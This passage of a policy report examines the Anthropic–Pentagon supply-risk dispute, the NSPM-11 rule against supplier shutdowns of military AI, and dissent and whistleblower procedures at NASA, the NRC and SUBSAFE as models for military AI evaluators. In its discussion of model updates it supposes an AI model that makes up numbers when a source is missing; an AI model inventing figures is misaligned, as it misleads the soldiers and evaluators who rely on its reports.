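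At the hearing in May, two of the judges stressed how unpredictable AI is. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box". Unpredictability is a good reason for caution, but it applies equally to the eight companies' models. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach". In her dissent, she argued that this law, too, requires malicious intent and that nobody had shown Anthropic had any.

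On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had appeared by late November.

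In the meantime, one designation is void and the other is in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the one in force as an active requirement. It also warns that the government could use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with military needs. Anthropic similarly argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

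The appeals court did not rule that a supplier may be punished for reporting a fault. But managers with billions of dollars of business at stake may not rely on that. They might keep a doubt about the model's limits out of the contract talks, and then the Pentagon's evaluators would not hear of it either. Neither ruling settles whether Anthropic was right that Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

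### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. A supplier also cannot see the classified operation it is judging. Michael said in a court declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon phone them for permission when it needed an exception to one of the restrictions. A commander under attack should not have to wait for a company's permission, and with eight suppliers might also have to remember eight sets of rules.

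Supporters of the Pentagon add that a military needs to know in advance what its tools will do. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that supplying a critical system while reserving control over lawful uses creates too much operational uncertainty.

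However, a model may not be capable of every lawful use. No law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren points out, so "any lawful use" leaves the Pentagon's own reviews to determine whether a model is reliable enough for one. The case for leaving the decision to the government therefore depends on the quality of those reviews. Kane and Chaudhry dislike private companies making such decisions, but they think the Pentagon's weak testing undermines its claim to be the only judge.

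The case for binding limits starts with the maker knowing things about its model that the buyer cannot easily discover. Anthropic has seen its models fail in training and in tests, and the consequences of a mistake in an autonomous weapon could be grave and irreversible. Engineers routinely set a maximum load for an aircraft, and nobody regards this as interfering with military command. If the maker's warning is only advice, officials in a hurry can set it aside, as the Ministry of Defence did with Boscombe Down's advice on the Chinook.

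An aircraft's load limit comes with calculations and test results that the buyer's engineers can check. If Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons came with similar evidence, military evaluators could repeat the tests on their own data and see whether the limit still made sense for a newer model. When a limit rests only on the company's judgement, the buyer has to trust that judgement, and the supplier may have commercial or political reasons for it as well as technical ones.

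The restriction on mass surveillance is harder to defend on technical grounds. Anthropic claimed that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and evaluators could test that claim. But its main argument was that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. That may well be true, but knowing how its model fails gives a company no special authority on what the law should be. Although both restrictions were part of the same contract dispute, it is possible to accept one without accepting the other.

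The Pentagon could learn most of what a model's maker knows without giving the maker a veto. A rule could require the maker to disclose the limits it knows about, with evidence, and require a named official to sign a risk acceptance before exceeding them. The Pentagon would keep the decision, and there would be a record of who made it and what they knew. Anthropic might still refuse to sell on those terms, as any company may.

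### The rule against switching a model off

NSPM-11, the White House's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can meet these requirements through contract clauses "or other means".

The memorandum's approval wording may apply only to changes, so it is unclear whether the government can also permit a supplier to disable a system. The summary in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) suggests that a supplier could do so with prior approval. That would matter if a company discovered a dangerous fault and the quickest remedy was to turn the model off.

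Agencies must terminate contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the central demand as no "kill switches", backed by the threat of termination. Breaking Defense interprets the memorandum as covering any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI, but the termination clause is narrower because it requires repeated conduct. The policies also include reliability, so an agency could in principle use the clause against a supplier whose models kept failing.

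Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for test and evaluation, and must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense notes that such exceptions could allow the use of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model in use at the National Security Agency. They could also let government testers keep examining models from a supplier the armed forces are no longer allowed to use.

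There are good safety reasons for the rule. An unannounced change could make a tested model behave in an untested way, and soldiers who rely on a system can die if somebody turns it off. As Lin described it, Anthropic could not reach Claude Gov, so the model already met most of the technical requirement. That left the contract and the way Anthropic had trained the model.

The rule could cause difficulty for evaluators when it is applied to training. When a drone report is missing, the model should decline to give a number. A company would have to train the model to do that, and an officer who urgently wanted a number might regard this behaviour as a constraint on military operations. An evaluator can tell a useful refusal from an obstructive one by checking whether the model had the information it needed. The memorandum doesn't include that distinction, so it would have to be written into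 the contract or the test plan.

Suppose the company learns from its civilian customers that the model makes up numbers when a source is missing, and trains a corrected version. The published text of NSPM-11 does not require the company to tell the Army about the fault, although the company's contract might. If the company does tell the Army, it must wait for approval before replacing the model. The memorandum does not set a deadline for the Army's reply or name the official who must give it. Until the approval arrives, the Army can keep using the old model for its vehicle counts every morning.

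## How can technical dissent be given a formal route?

An evaluator who doubted the Army's vehicle counts could write to several officials, but it is not clear that any of them would have to reply. Written procedures at NASA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, require a reply to technical dissent. The American military has two older programmes, for nuclear weapons and for submarines, in which specialists outside the project examine a system before it enters service.

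### NASA's joint statement of facts

Since losing the shuttle Columbia, NASA has divided authority over its missions between two chains. Programme managers are responsible for delivering the mission. Technical authorities for engineering, safety and health follow the same project but answer to managers outside it. Both chains report to the Administrator, who heads the agency. According to NASA's archived *Technical Authority FAQs* from 2008, the split is meant to let each side check the other.

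The technical authorities also have some independent funding. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) reports that NASA considered narrowing their formal role that year but, after reviewing comments, decided against it and kept its model of independent funding. Under the plan that followed (NASA, 2018), officials were to identify the minimum core of posts that needed independent funding and look for gaps. They were also to correct documents that did not match how NASA actually paid for the work, so the financial separation was less clear in practice than on paper.

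If a decision leaves a risk to people, NASA's requirements for spaceflight programmes, NPR 7120.5F, allow the manager to accept that risk only after the technical authority concurs and the safety organisation agrees that the risk is acceptable. The people who will bear the risk, or their representatives, must also consent beforehand, a right the Chinook's crews did not have.

A specialist who still disagrees can support the decision anyway or file a formal dissent. NASA (2023) defines this as a substantive disagreement with a decision, important enough to need "a timely review and decision by higher-level management". It works as follows:

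1. The two sides write one document together. It sets out the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and what each side recommends.
2. A representative of each side approves the document. They send it to the next level of management in both chains and notify the level above that.
3. The managers decide, record the decision and give the dissenter a copy.
4. A dissenter who is unhappy with the outcome can appeal to the next level, and eventually to the Administrator.

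The joint document makes it hard for a manager to shorten and soften an objection, because the objector has to approve the text. Notifying a second level of management could have mattered in 1986, when Aldrich, two levels above Mulloy, heard nothing about Challenger's seals. But somebody would have had to file a dissent first, and the engineers who objected most strongly worked for a contractor.

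Writing the document takes time, and the two sides may dispute the facts as well as the conclusion. If the matter is urgent, they can present it orally and write it up afterwards. The definition requires a "timely" decision but doesn't specify a number of days. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a set of slides from 2008, lists competence in the subject and a professional manner among dissenters' duties. These are fair requirements, but a manager could use the second against somebody who is justifiably upset.

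NASA last changed the process in August 2020, according to the revision history in its December 2023 governance handbook (NASA, 2023). There does not seem to be a public count of formal dissents or of how many succeeded. In the best-known recent case, which is unusual, more than 280 current and former employees sent the interim administrator a formal dissent in July 2025 from what they called "rapid and wasteful changes" across the agency, as Flying reported. The procedure is poorly suited to such a letter because there is no single technical decision to review and no opposing engineer to agree the facts with.

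### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule took the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station in June 2024. Several of its thrusters failed as it approached the station, and engineers spent the summer arguing about whether the crew could safely return in it. In August NASA decided to bring it back without a crew. Starliner landed safely in September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

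NASA published an investigation of the Starliner flight in February 2026. It also reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category (NASASpaceflight, 2026). Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* describes an account of yelling in meetings, of people berating safety engineers while their microphones were muted, and of a climate in which managers ignored dissenting views. NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman said the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership, "not hardware".

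NASA did not at first classify the flight as a mishap of any kind, even though damage above $2 million is enough for a Type A mishap and the cost was more than a hundred times that. Isaacman attributed this to concern for the programme's reputation.

NASA had technical authorities and a formal dissent procedure throughout, but these did not guarantee people a fair hearing. An engineer with the right to appeal to the Administrator may still have to meet the next morning with the people who were shouting. However, NASA eventually chose the cautious option, although Boeing maintained that the capsule could carry the crew. The investigation is strong evidence of bad behaviour but much weaker evidence that the procedure failed to influence the most important decision.

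### Two routes at the nuclear regulator

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with a draft decision can use the non-concurrence process, refusing to endorse the document and explaining why in writing. Managers must address the objection before they issue the document. If the agency has already taken a position, the employee can file a differing professional opinion.

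For the image classifier, non-concurrence would suit an evaluator who noticed in September, before the approval, that winter pictures were missing, while a differing professional opinion would suit one who noticed in January.

Management Directive 10.159 (NRC, 2023) sets out the second route. The submitter describes the agency's position, explains what is wrong with it, proposes alternatives and assesses what could happen if nobody acts. They also rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. Anonymous submissions do not qualify, but a manager can make a submission on behalf of someone who wants to remain unidentified.

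A panel, normally of three people, then examines the case. The submitter can rank candidates for the panel, and one of them should normally be a member. No member should have authority over the submitter. The chair must be a senior manager or adviser, normally from another office, and cannot be the submitter's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. As far as possible, the panel should exclude anyone who helped to form the disputed position.

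The panel begins by writing a summary of the issues and asking the submitter to agree to it. Like NASA's joint statement, this prevents the panel from quietly answering an easier question. The panel can interview people, examine records and bring in outside experts. The submitter's qualifications and possible motives "should not be a factor".

The panel only advises, however. The director of the office that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, normally decides, so the evidence-gathering is more independent than the decision. The director must give the submitter a written decision with reasons that an independent reader could follow, and set dates for any follow-up work.

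An employee can appeal to the NRC's executive director, or to the commissioners if the office involved reports directly to them. The original decision-maker must answer the appeal in writing. Contractors can file a differing opinion but cannot appeal. This would be a serious gap in a military AI programme, where many evaluators work for contractors.

When the case closes, the submitter can ask for publication, and managers decide how much to release. The NRC keeps the file for 30 years. If staff send the commissioners a document that is the subject of a differing opinion, they must enclose the case file. An approver at the Pentagon or the Ministry of Defence has no equivalent guarantee of seeing an evaluator's objection.

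### From six months to about four weeks

The 2023 directive sets these goals for a differing professional opinion:

| Step | Working days |
|---|---|
| Screen the submission | 10 |
| Try to settle it informally | 10 |
| Appoint the panel | 10 |
| Panel writes its report | 75 |
| Director decides | 30 |
| Total | 135 |

An employee then has 15 working days to appeal, and the appeal should take no more than 77. An evaluator who filed in early January because of snow would be due a decision in July, after the snow had melted, and an answer to any appeal in mid-November. These are goals, and the NRC has not always met them.

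The disputed decision usually stays in force while the submission is reviewed, and the submitter must still carry out tasks that follow from the decision. Managers should act on a submission that raises an immediate danger, but filing one does not itself suspend the decision.

A case at the Palo Verde nuclear power station in Arizona shows why that matters. One of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days with only one generator, and the owner asked for 21 days and then for up to 62. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, recounts in *NRC's Decision Making* (2017) that the NRC agreed and that staff filed differing opinions against the approvals. His subtitle, "18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong", suggests that he disagreed with the outcome. Even a panel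 that met the 2023 goals would have reported months after the 62 days had run out.

In March 2026 the NRC sharply shortened both routes. *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports new targets of 11 to 15 working days for a non-concurrence, which used to take 59, and 11 to 21 for a differing professional opinion. A screening tool ranks cases by safety significance so the most serious get the most effort. Staff check whether the agency has already dealt with the same issue, and the people assigned to a case work on nothing else until they finish. Anyone filing now may need to check which of the 2023 panel rules still apply.

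The NRC had good reasons to resolve dissents faster. Mike King, its executive director, said that many disputes were "not all that safety significant" and that nobody wanted to spend years on them. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 had directed the agency to keep any delay from a dissent in proportion to the safety issue. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank, argued similarly after a workshop with former commissioners, managers and staff. A fast answer also helps the dissenter, especially if the reactor is already running.

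The old panel had 75 working days for its report alone. Reviewers with about 15 can read documents and interview people, but they may have no time to order a new experiment. The NRC tried its new process on two non-concurrences, which took 7.5 working days on average. That is encouraging, but two cases are very few, and neither was a differing professional opinion. A short limit also makes the first screening more important, because an issue wrongly ranked as minor will get little time and few people.

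### Who uses the routes, and what happens to them

The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year, and staff use the two formal routes about ten times a year or fewer. Use was somewhat higher in the past, though an NRC chart shows no more than 25 non-concurrences in any year between 2007 and 2019. Low use could mean that staff settle most disagreements by talking, as the agency hopes, or that they are afraid to use the routes.

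Surveys offer some support for the second explanation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys in which only 15% of the workforce were willing to raise a safety concern as a differing professional opinion, and 53% said their colleagues would not use non-concurrence. The share who said fear of reprisal would stop them from disclosing a suspected violation of the law rose every year from 2010 to 2015, when it reached 13%.

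People who had used the routes were also unhappy. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes how the agency's own enforcement office surveyed dissenters. Three-quarters said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work and 25% thought they had missed a promotion. Only 32% said managers had fully considered their views before deciding.

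These percentages probably represent few people, since few file, and someone who loses an argument may be inclined to think nobody listened. A poor performance review can also have causes other than dissent. But the NRC's inspector general, who investigates misconduct at the agency, substantiated several of the claims about performance reviews.

In January 2018 the NRC circulated a 100-page study of reprisal, written by Renee Pedersen, who had run both dissent routes for many years. Lochbaum obtained it that June through a Freedom of Information Act request. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) argued that the regulator had the kind of culture it would criticise in a power company. An NRC review then collected staff complaints about the routes and made recommendations, some of which the 2023 directive carried out.

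The directive forbids reprisal and tells managers to keep a dissent from harming anyone's performance review. It also lists seven places to complain. Such rules are difficult to enforce because a manager who wants to punish somebody can usually find another reason, and the directive expressly allows unrelated action against a dissenter to continue. (The next section covers the protection that the law provides.)

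There does not seem to be a public tally of how often dissent changes a decision, and a count based on published cases would be misleading. If the NRC accepts an objection during the early informal stage, the submitter withdraws the opinion and the agency keeps the file for internal use only. The published record would therefore omit some of the quickest successes but include objections that failed after the full process.

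An NRC staff paper proposing changes to reactor inspections records a non-concurrence about how inspectors would decide which findings were too minor to pursue. The commissioners approved the new criteria on 25 March 2026, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). Unlike Aldrich, they had been told of the dissent when they made their decision, but their vote does not show whether staff had already changed the proposal because of it.

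The written record can also be useful to outsiders. In September 2026 Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, two senior Democrats on the congressional spending committees, wrote to the NRC about its rewriting of 47 regulations. They asked for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about the changes, and for managers' responses (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Congress could not request objections this precisely if staff had raised them only in conversation.

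The last appeal goes to the head of the agency, so the procedure depends on that person's independence. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who had spoken out for the agency's independence. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* quotes Seth Cohen, an Energy Department lawyer, telling a meeting to assume that the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do". More than 400 people have left the NRC since Trump took office. Even an excellent panel report may achieve little if the person who receives it expects to be dismissed for agreeing with it.

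### Weapons laboratories and nuclear weapons

The Energy Department, which owns Sandia and the other weapons laboratories, has a process similar to the NRC's, set out in Order 442.2. Federal and contractor staff can submit a differing professional opinion on a technical matter of environment, safety or health. A panel examines it, a designated manager decides, and the submitter can appeal. The order dates from 2011, so staff would need to check the current edition for deadlines. Glenn Fowler had no such process in 1974 and had to write to a general, with no guarantee of a result.

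Contractors run nearly all of the department's laboratories and plants, so how they treat people who raise concerns matters a great deal. GAO (2016) examined this and heard of cases in which the department did little or nothing after contractors intimidated employees. One subcontractor lost its contract after reporting safety concerns. An employee lost her job, allegedly because she had cooperated with GAO. The report did not test the differing opinion process, but someone who had heard of these cases would probably hesitate to use it.

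The Pentagon's nuclear weapon system safety groups review nuclear weapons together with their aircraft or missiles, handling equipment and procedures. They do this during design, before the weapon enters service, and again once units have it. Members come from the armed service that owns the weapon and from outside it, including the Energy Department. The groups check whether there are positive measures to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, prevent inadvertent or unauthorised arming and launch, and keep the weapon secure.

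The groups recommend safety rules and changes, and more senior officials decide whether to adopt them. Service instructions have allowed a member who disagrees with the majority to submit a minority report. Anyone relying on this provision should confirm the current wording, especially whether the minority report must be sent with the main report to the deciding official, since a dissent that stays in the group's files cannot inform the decision.

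Review groups with outside members already existed while Sandia was trying to get older bombs modified or withdrawn, but their regular reviews did not, on their own, get the W69 off alert. The groups may have prevented other accidents that nobody heard about, since there is no record of an accident that a safety rule prevents.

### The submarine that could not surface

On 10 April 1963 the American submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive with 129 people on board. The Navy's investigators thought that a pipe had probably burst and flooded the engine room, and that the submarine then could not blow enough water out of its tanks to surface. The Navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, within months.

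SUBSAFE covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out or help the vessel recover from flooding. The Navy requires "objective quality evidence" for those parts, which means records of measurements, tests or inspections that somebody else can verify. An experienced engineer's assurance does not count. If the record for a weld is missing, the builders have to inspect the weld again or replace it, even if everyone remembers that it was fine.

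Three parties have to agree before a submarine gets its certificate. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, an independent technical authority decides which designs and repairs are acceptable, and a safety and quality office checks that the evidence exists. The manager can choose the cheapest option, but only from those the authority has accepted. The submarine stays in port until all three have signed, so the power to stop it doesn't depend on anyone being brave enough to object.

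Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan described the results of the Navy's SUBSAFE programme to a House committee in 2003, when Congress was looking for lessons for NASA. The Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It had lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE certified. Not all of this improvement is due to the programme, because many of the earlier losses were of primitive boats, and designs and training also improved.

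The system also depends on honest records. For decades, a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, supplied steel submarine-hull castings with falsified strength test results. Its former metallurgist, Elaine Thomas, pleaded guilty to fraud in 2021. Inspectors who checked that the certificates were in order could not tell that the numbers were invented. Only an independent retest of the steel would have revealed the fraud.

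### Real dissenters and appointed ones

An organisation that finds dissent uncomfortable might prefer to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against each decision. The role would not require bravery, and nobody would take the criticism personally.

Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers tested the idea in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). People discussed a problem in small groups, and one person in each group argued for a minority view. In some groups, the others believed that this person meant it. In the rest, they knew that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. Depending on the group, they also knew that the advocate privately agreed with the arguments, knew that the advocate privately disagreed, or did not know the advocate's own view.

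Groups produced more and better solutions with a sincere dissenter than with any of the three advocates. One of those advocates was known to believe the arguments, so suspected insincerity was not the only reason the advocates did less well. In a companion experiment, Nemeth and colleagues found that an appointed advocate tended to make people think of more support for what they already believed. These people may have felt that they had considered the other side and could stop.

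The experiments used short discussions with little at stake, and they measured the ideas produced, not whether a decision was correct. They also compared two kinds of dissent, so they do not show that an appointed critic is useless. In a 1990 review of earlier experiments, Charles Schwenk found that groups with a devil's advocate did better than groups that simply took an expert's recommendation. A programme with no dissenters might well appoint a devil's advocate. But if an evaluator already thinks the classifier will fail in snow, a manager should listen to that person before asking a colleague to pretend to disagree.

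### Advice, an answer or a veto

A defence ministry setting up a formal route for its evaluators' dissent has to decide how much power to give it. The weakest option is advice only, as with Britain's ethics panel, the nuclear weapon safety groups and, for most purposes, the Pentagon's operational test office. Advisers cannot delay a weapon that soldiers need, so a programme has less reason to hide things from them. They can also be frank, because a mistaken warning wastes only the time it takes to read. But an official in a hurry can ignore them without consequence. The Chinook's testers could not make anyone respond, though they had every other advantage an adviser could want.

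A duty to answer dissent in writing makes it harder to ignore, because some bad reasons are embarrassing to sign. An official told "we have not tested this" may find it easy to say "we cannot delay" in a meeting, but harder to sign that as an answer. The official keeps full authority, so commanders have little to object to. However, the reply may be formulaic or late. At Palo Verde, the reactor could use its whole extension before a panel had time to finish.

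Giving reviewers the power to stop a programme addresses the problem of late reviews, because the programme then has a reason to get the review done quickly. It also shifts the burden of proof from those who raise a concern to those who want to proceed. Thiokol's engineers had to show that the seals would fail, whereas a submarine builder has to show that the weld is sound.

The main objection to a veto is that it lets an engineer make a decision for which the commander is held responsible. If an engineer refuses to approve drones and soldiers die for lack of them, the commander rather than the engineer will have to explain the deaths. An engineer who is blamed for accidents but never for delays has a strong incentive to refuse, and after a few years the armed forces might be getting very safe equipment too late to use it.

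The Navy gives SUBSAFE's technical authority a narrow veto, which acts as a technical limit, like an aircraft's maximum load. The authority cannot refuse a submarine because it is noisy or expensive, or because the mission seems unwise. The commander still decides where to send the submarine and is responsible for the result.

Another answer is to let a more senior official overrule the veto in writing. This returns responsibility to one person, who has authority over both the engineer and the programme and has read the objection. It works only if overruling is rare, because signing becomes little more than a formality if it is as common as NASA's waivers for shuttle hazards.

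The choice can depend on the concern. A ministry could owe every evaluator an answer but reserve the power to halt a system for cases in which it could kill somebody and the programme has skipped a test that its own rules require. A technical authority outside the programme would hold that power, rather than the evaluator, and the halt might lapse after 15 working days unless the authority could show that the test was still missing. Under such a rule, the attack drone would wait for its snow trial. The software that labels photographs would probably stay in use while the evaluator waited for a written answer.

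The drone's supporters could fairly point out that if someone raises the concern in May, a snow trial cannot be run within 15 days. Waiting for winter would keep the drone out of use all summer, when the concern does not apply. A sensible halt would cover only flights over snow. This would disrupt operations much less than halting the whole system, and it greatly weakens the objection about command.

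### What an AI route would need

The NRC's directive would be a reasonable starting point for a military AI programme, but its panels mostly review documents, and reviewers cannot tell from documents whether a model can detect a truck under snow. They would need to run the model themselves, with access to the exact version in use, its settings, the records of earlier tests, and enough of the training data to check what was missing. For a commercial model, they would need material held by the company as well as the Army's classified reports.

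Before any dispute arises, the contract has to provide for access to the supplier's records, because a supplier has little reason to open them to somebody who suspects a fault. If the supplier or the programme refuses access, the reviewers should be able to treat the missing evidence as a high risk, so that neither can win a dispute by withholding it. The Pentagon's safety standard already takes this approach when a programme leaves out required software checks.

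Few people understand machine learning, have security clearance and are independent of both the programme and its supplier. Clearing new reviewers can take months, so a ministry that began looking for them after a complaint would miss any useful deadline. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps a list of specialists from across the agency who can quickly assess a submission, and the armed forces could keep a similar list of people who already have clearance. The evaluator should be able to nominate one member of the panel, as at the NRC. Evaluators who work for contractors should have the same right of appeal as everyone else.

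The new NRC limit of 21 working days is about right for many questions about software, provided that the tests already exist. Testers can run a stored set of winter pictures through a classifier in an afternoon. If nobody has winter pictures, the panel could answer within the limit that the concern is unresolved, restrict the use of the system in snow and set a date for the missing test. The 21 days should run from when the evaluator files the concern, because a slow programme could delay the answer indefinitely if they ran from when the reviewers received the data.

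The answer to a concern should name the version of the model and the conditions it applies to, give reasons, and be signed by the official who accepts the remaining risk. "Version 4 of the classifier is acceptable for daytime use without snow cover" gives a unit something to follow and the evaluator something to check, while "the classifier is acceptable" is too vague for either. The evaluator's full statement should be attached and go to whoever approves the system. Much of this would be classified, but a ministry could still publish how many concerns it received, how many led to a change and how long the answers took.

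The civilian procedures are least suited to model updates. The NRC will not reopen an issue it has already considered without significant new information, which is sensible for equipment that rarely changes, such as a diesel generator. But a company may replace an AI model every few weeks, and each replacement could bring back a fault that the previous version had fixed. If evaluators had to file a new dissent each time, they would soon give up, and the panel would soon stop reading them.

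It would be simpler to add the test to the programme's permanent set once a panel has accepted a concern. Testers would run it on every new version before release and send the evaluator the result, and a worse score would reopen the case without another form. The test pictures would have to stay hidden from the company, and somebody would need to add new ones from time to time because snow in March, for example, looks quite different from snow in December.

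## What can an evaluator do when the chain says no?

An evaluator whose concern has been rejected at every level of a programme can still take it outside, to an inspector general, a legislator, a court or a newspaper. Whistleblowing laws mostly protect the evaluator, by forbidding managers to retaliate and offering a remedy to people who suffer retaliation. They seldom require anyone to investigate the technical concern, such as whether a drone can recognise a truck under snow. An evaluator could therefore win back a lost job while the drone kept flying with the same model.

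### Three testers at one desk

In the United States, an evaluator's rights depend on their employer. Suppose an Army captain, a civil servant and a company engineer test the attack drone together. All three notice that nobody has flown it over snow, and the programme manager tells them to drop the subject.

The captain has the widest freedom to complain. *Protected communications; prohibition of retaliatory personnel actions* (10 U.S.C. 1034) bars anyone from restricting a service member's lawful communication with a member of Congress or an inspector general. The law protects such a message even if it contains no evidence of wrongdoing. It protects a complaint to a commander only if the complaint contains certain kinds of information, such as evidence of a broken law, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

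An October 2025 memo put one assistant secretary in charge of the department's dealings with Congress (Department of War, 2025). The memo cannot override section 1034, but a captain who had read only the memo might not know that.

If the Army then gives the captain a bad posting, an inspector general has to consider the complaint. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Military Whistleblowers*, to uphold it the investigation must find that the captain made a protected communication (or seemed about to), that somebody took or threatened an unfavourable action, that this person knew about the communication, and that the action would not have happened without it. Anyone subject to military law who retaliates on purpose also commits an offence, under a provision reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*.

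Section 1034 also covers the original concern. When a service member alleges reprisal, the inspector general must separately investigate the wrongdoing or danger the member reported, unless somebody has already done so adequately. The captain therefore has a right to an investigation of the snow problem, but only after alleging reprisal for raising it.

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers the civil servant, who can take a reprisal complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, a small independent agency, then to an appeals board and finally to a federal court. The Office of Special Counsel can also act before any reprisal. If it finds a substantial likelihood that a disclosure shows serious wrongdoing or danger, it sends the disclosure to the head of the department, who must investigate and report back, normally within 60 days. The civil servant can comment on the report before it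 goes to the President and Congress. This is the closest any American route comes to requiring an answer to a technical claim, although the department investigates itself. The route also depends on both offices functioning. President Trump dismissed the special counsel in 2025, and the appeals board had too few members to decide cases for several months of that year.

The company engineer has the narrowest choice of whom to tell. Section 4701 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code protects disclosures to Congress, an inspector general, GAO, the Pentagon officials who manage the contract, law enforcement, a court, or somebody at the company whose job is to deal with misconduct. Telling a journalist is not protected, and telling a team leader might not be. Even disclosures to the listed recipients are protected only if the engineer reasonably believes the information is evidence of wrongdoing on the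 contract or a danger to the public.

The engineer can, however, take a reprisal claim against the company to a jury. The Pentagon's inspector general must first investigate any complaint that is not frivolous and report within 180 days. The department then has 30 days to order a remedy or refuse one. If it refuses, or if 210 days pass without an order, the engineer can sue. The wait may be longer if the engineer agrees to give the inspector general up to 180 more days. An employment contract cannot waive these rights.

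A company also cannot excuse a dismissal by saying that the customer asked for it, unless an official with the authority to do so gave an order that left the company no choice. DoW OIG's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation Goldbelt Integrated Logistics Services, LLC Crane, Indiana* (2026) describes a case in which a government civilian told the company to remove a worker who had made disclosures during a Navy investigation of that civilian. In March 2026 the inspector general upheld the complaint, finding against both the civilian and the company.

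| Evaluator | Who looks into a reprisal | Who must look into the technical claim |
|---|---|---|
| Service member | An inspector general | The same inspector general, once the member alleges reprisal |
| Civil servant | Office of Special Counsel, appeals board, courts | The head of the department, if the Office of Special Counsel refers it |
| Contractor's employee | The Pentagon's inspector general, then a court | Nobody, under section 4701 |

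### Intelligence work and clearances

Section 4701 does not cover contractors' staff who work for an intelligence agency if their disclosure concerns the agency's activities or came out of that work. This exception affects military AI because the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, took over much of the image-recognition work on the Maven targeting software in 2023. A contractor's engineer testing Maven's detectors for that agency would have to rely on a separate law, which forbids reprisals but offers no jury trial.

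Intelligence staff can take an "urgent concern" to Congress through their inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The legal definition covers serious problems in intelligence work but excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters".

Managers can also punish an evaluator by revoking a security clearance. In 1988 the Supreme Court held, in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, that the civil service appeals board could not review the merits of a clearance decision. A later law forbids agencies to revoke a clearance in reprisal for a lawful disclosure, but reviewers inside the government hear the complaint. The Black Vault's *DoD IG Releases Final UAP Whistleblower Reprisal Report* describes one such complaint, from a person who lost access to classified information. The inspector general closed the case in February 2025, and the public got a heavily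 redacted file eleven months later. An evaluator in this position loses both the job and access to the test records that could serve as evidence.

### When a disagreement is not a disclosure

The law protects a civil servant's disagreement with a lawful policy decision only if the person reasonably believes that the decision involves a broken rule, gross mismanagement, a substantial and specific danger or something similar. An evaluator's honest warning about safety may therefore be unprotected, because accepting a known risk is usually a lawful decision that somebody has the authority to make.

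In a 2004 case about a civilian employee of the Air Force, a federal appeals court held that a lawful policy counts as gross mismanagement only if reasonable people could not debate whether it was a mistake. The dispute over the drone's 500 trials would not meet that standard, because the data were consistent with both the evaluator's estimate and the manager's.

Danger to the public is a better argument, but the same court looks at how likely, how soon and how severe the harm would be. In September, an evaluator worried about snow can show that the harm would be severe. Showing that it is likely or near is harder, because nobody has run the test that would give the likelihood. The company engineer might also have to argue that soldiers in a friendly truck are members of the public.

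An evaluator should therefore lead with any broken rule. "The plan required winter trials, nobody flew them, and the report says that testing was complete" describes possible misconduct that an investigator can check in a day. "The risk is too high" can be answered by saying that somebody senior disagreed. A civil servant, unlike the company engineer, can reduce this problem by going to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, because the law protects lawful disclosures to them whatever they contain.

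### Seven days to look credible

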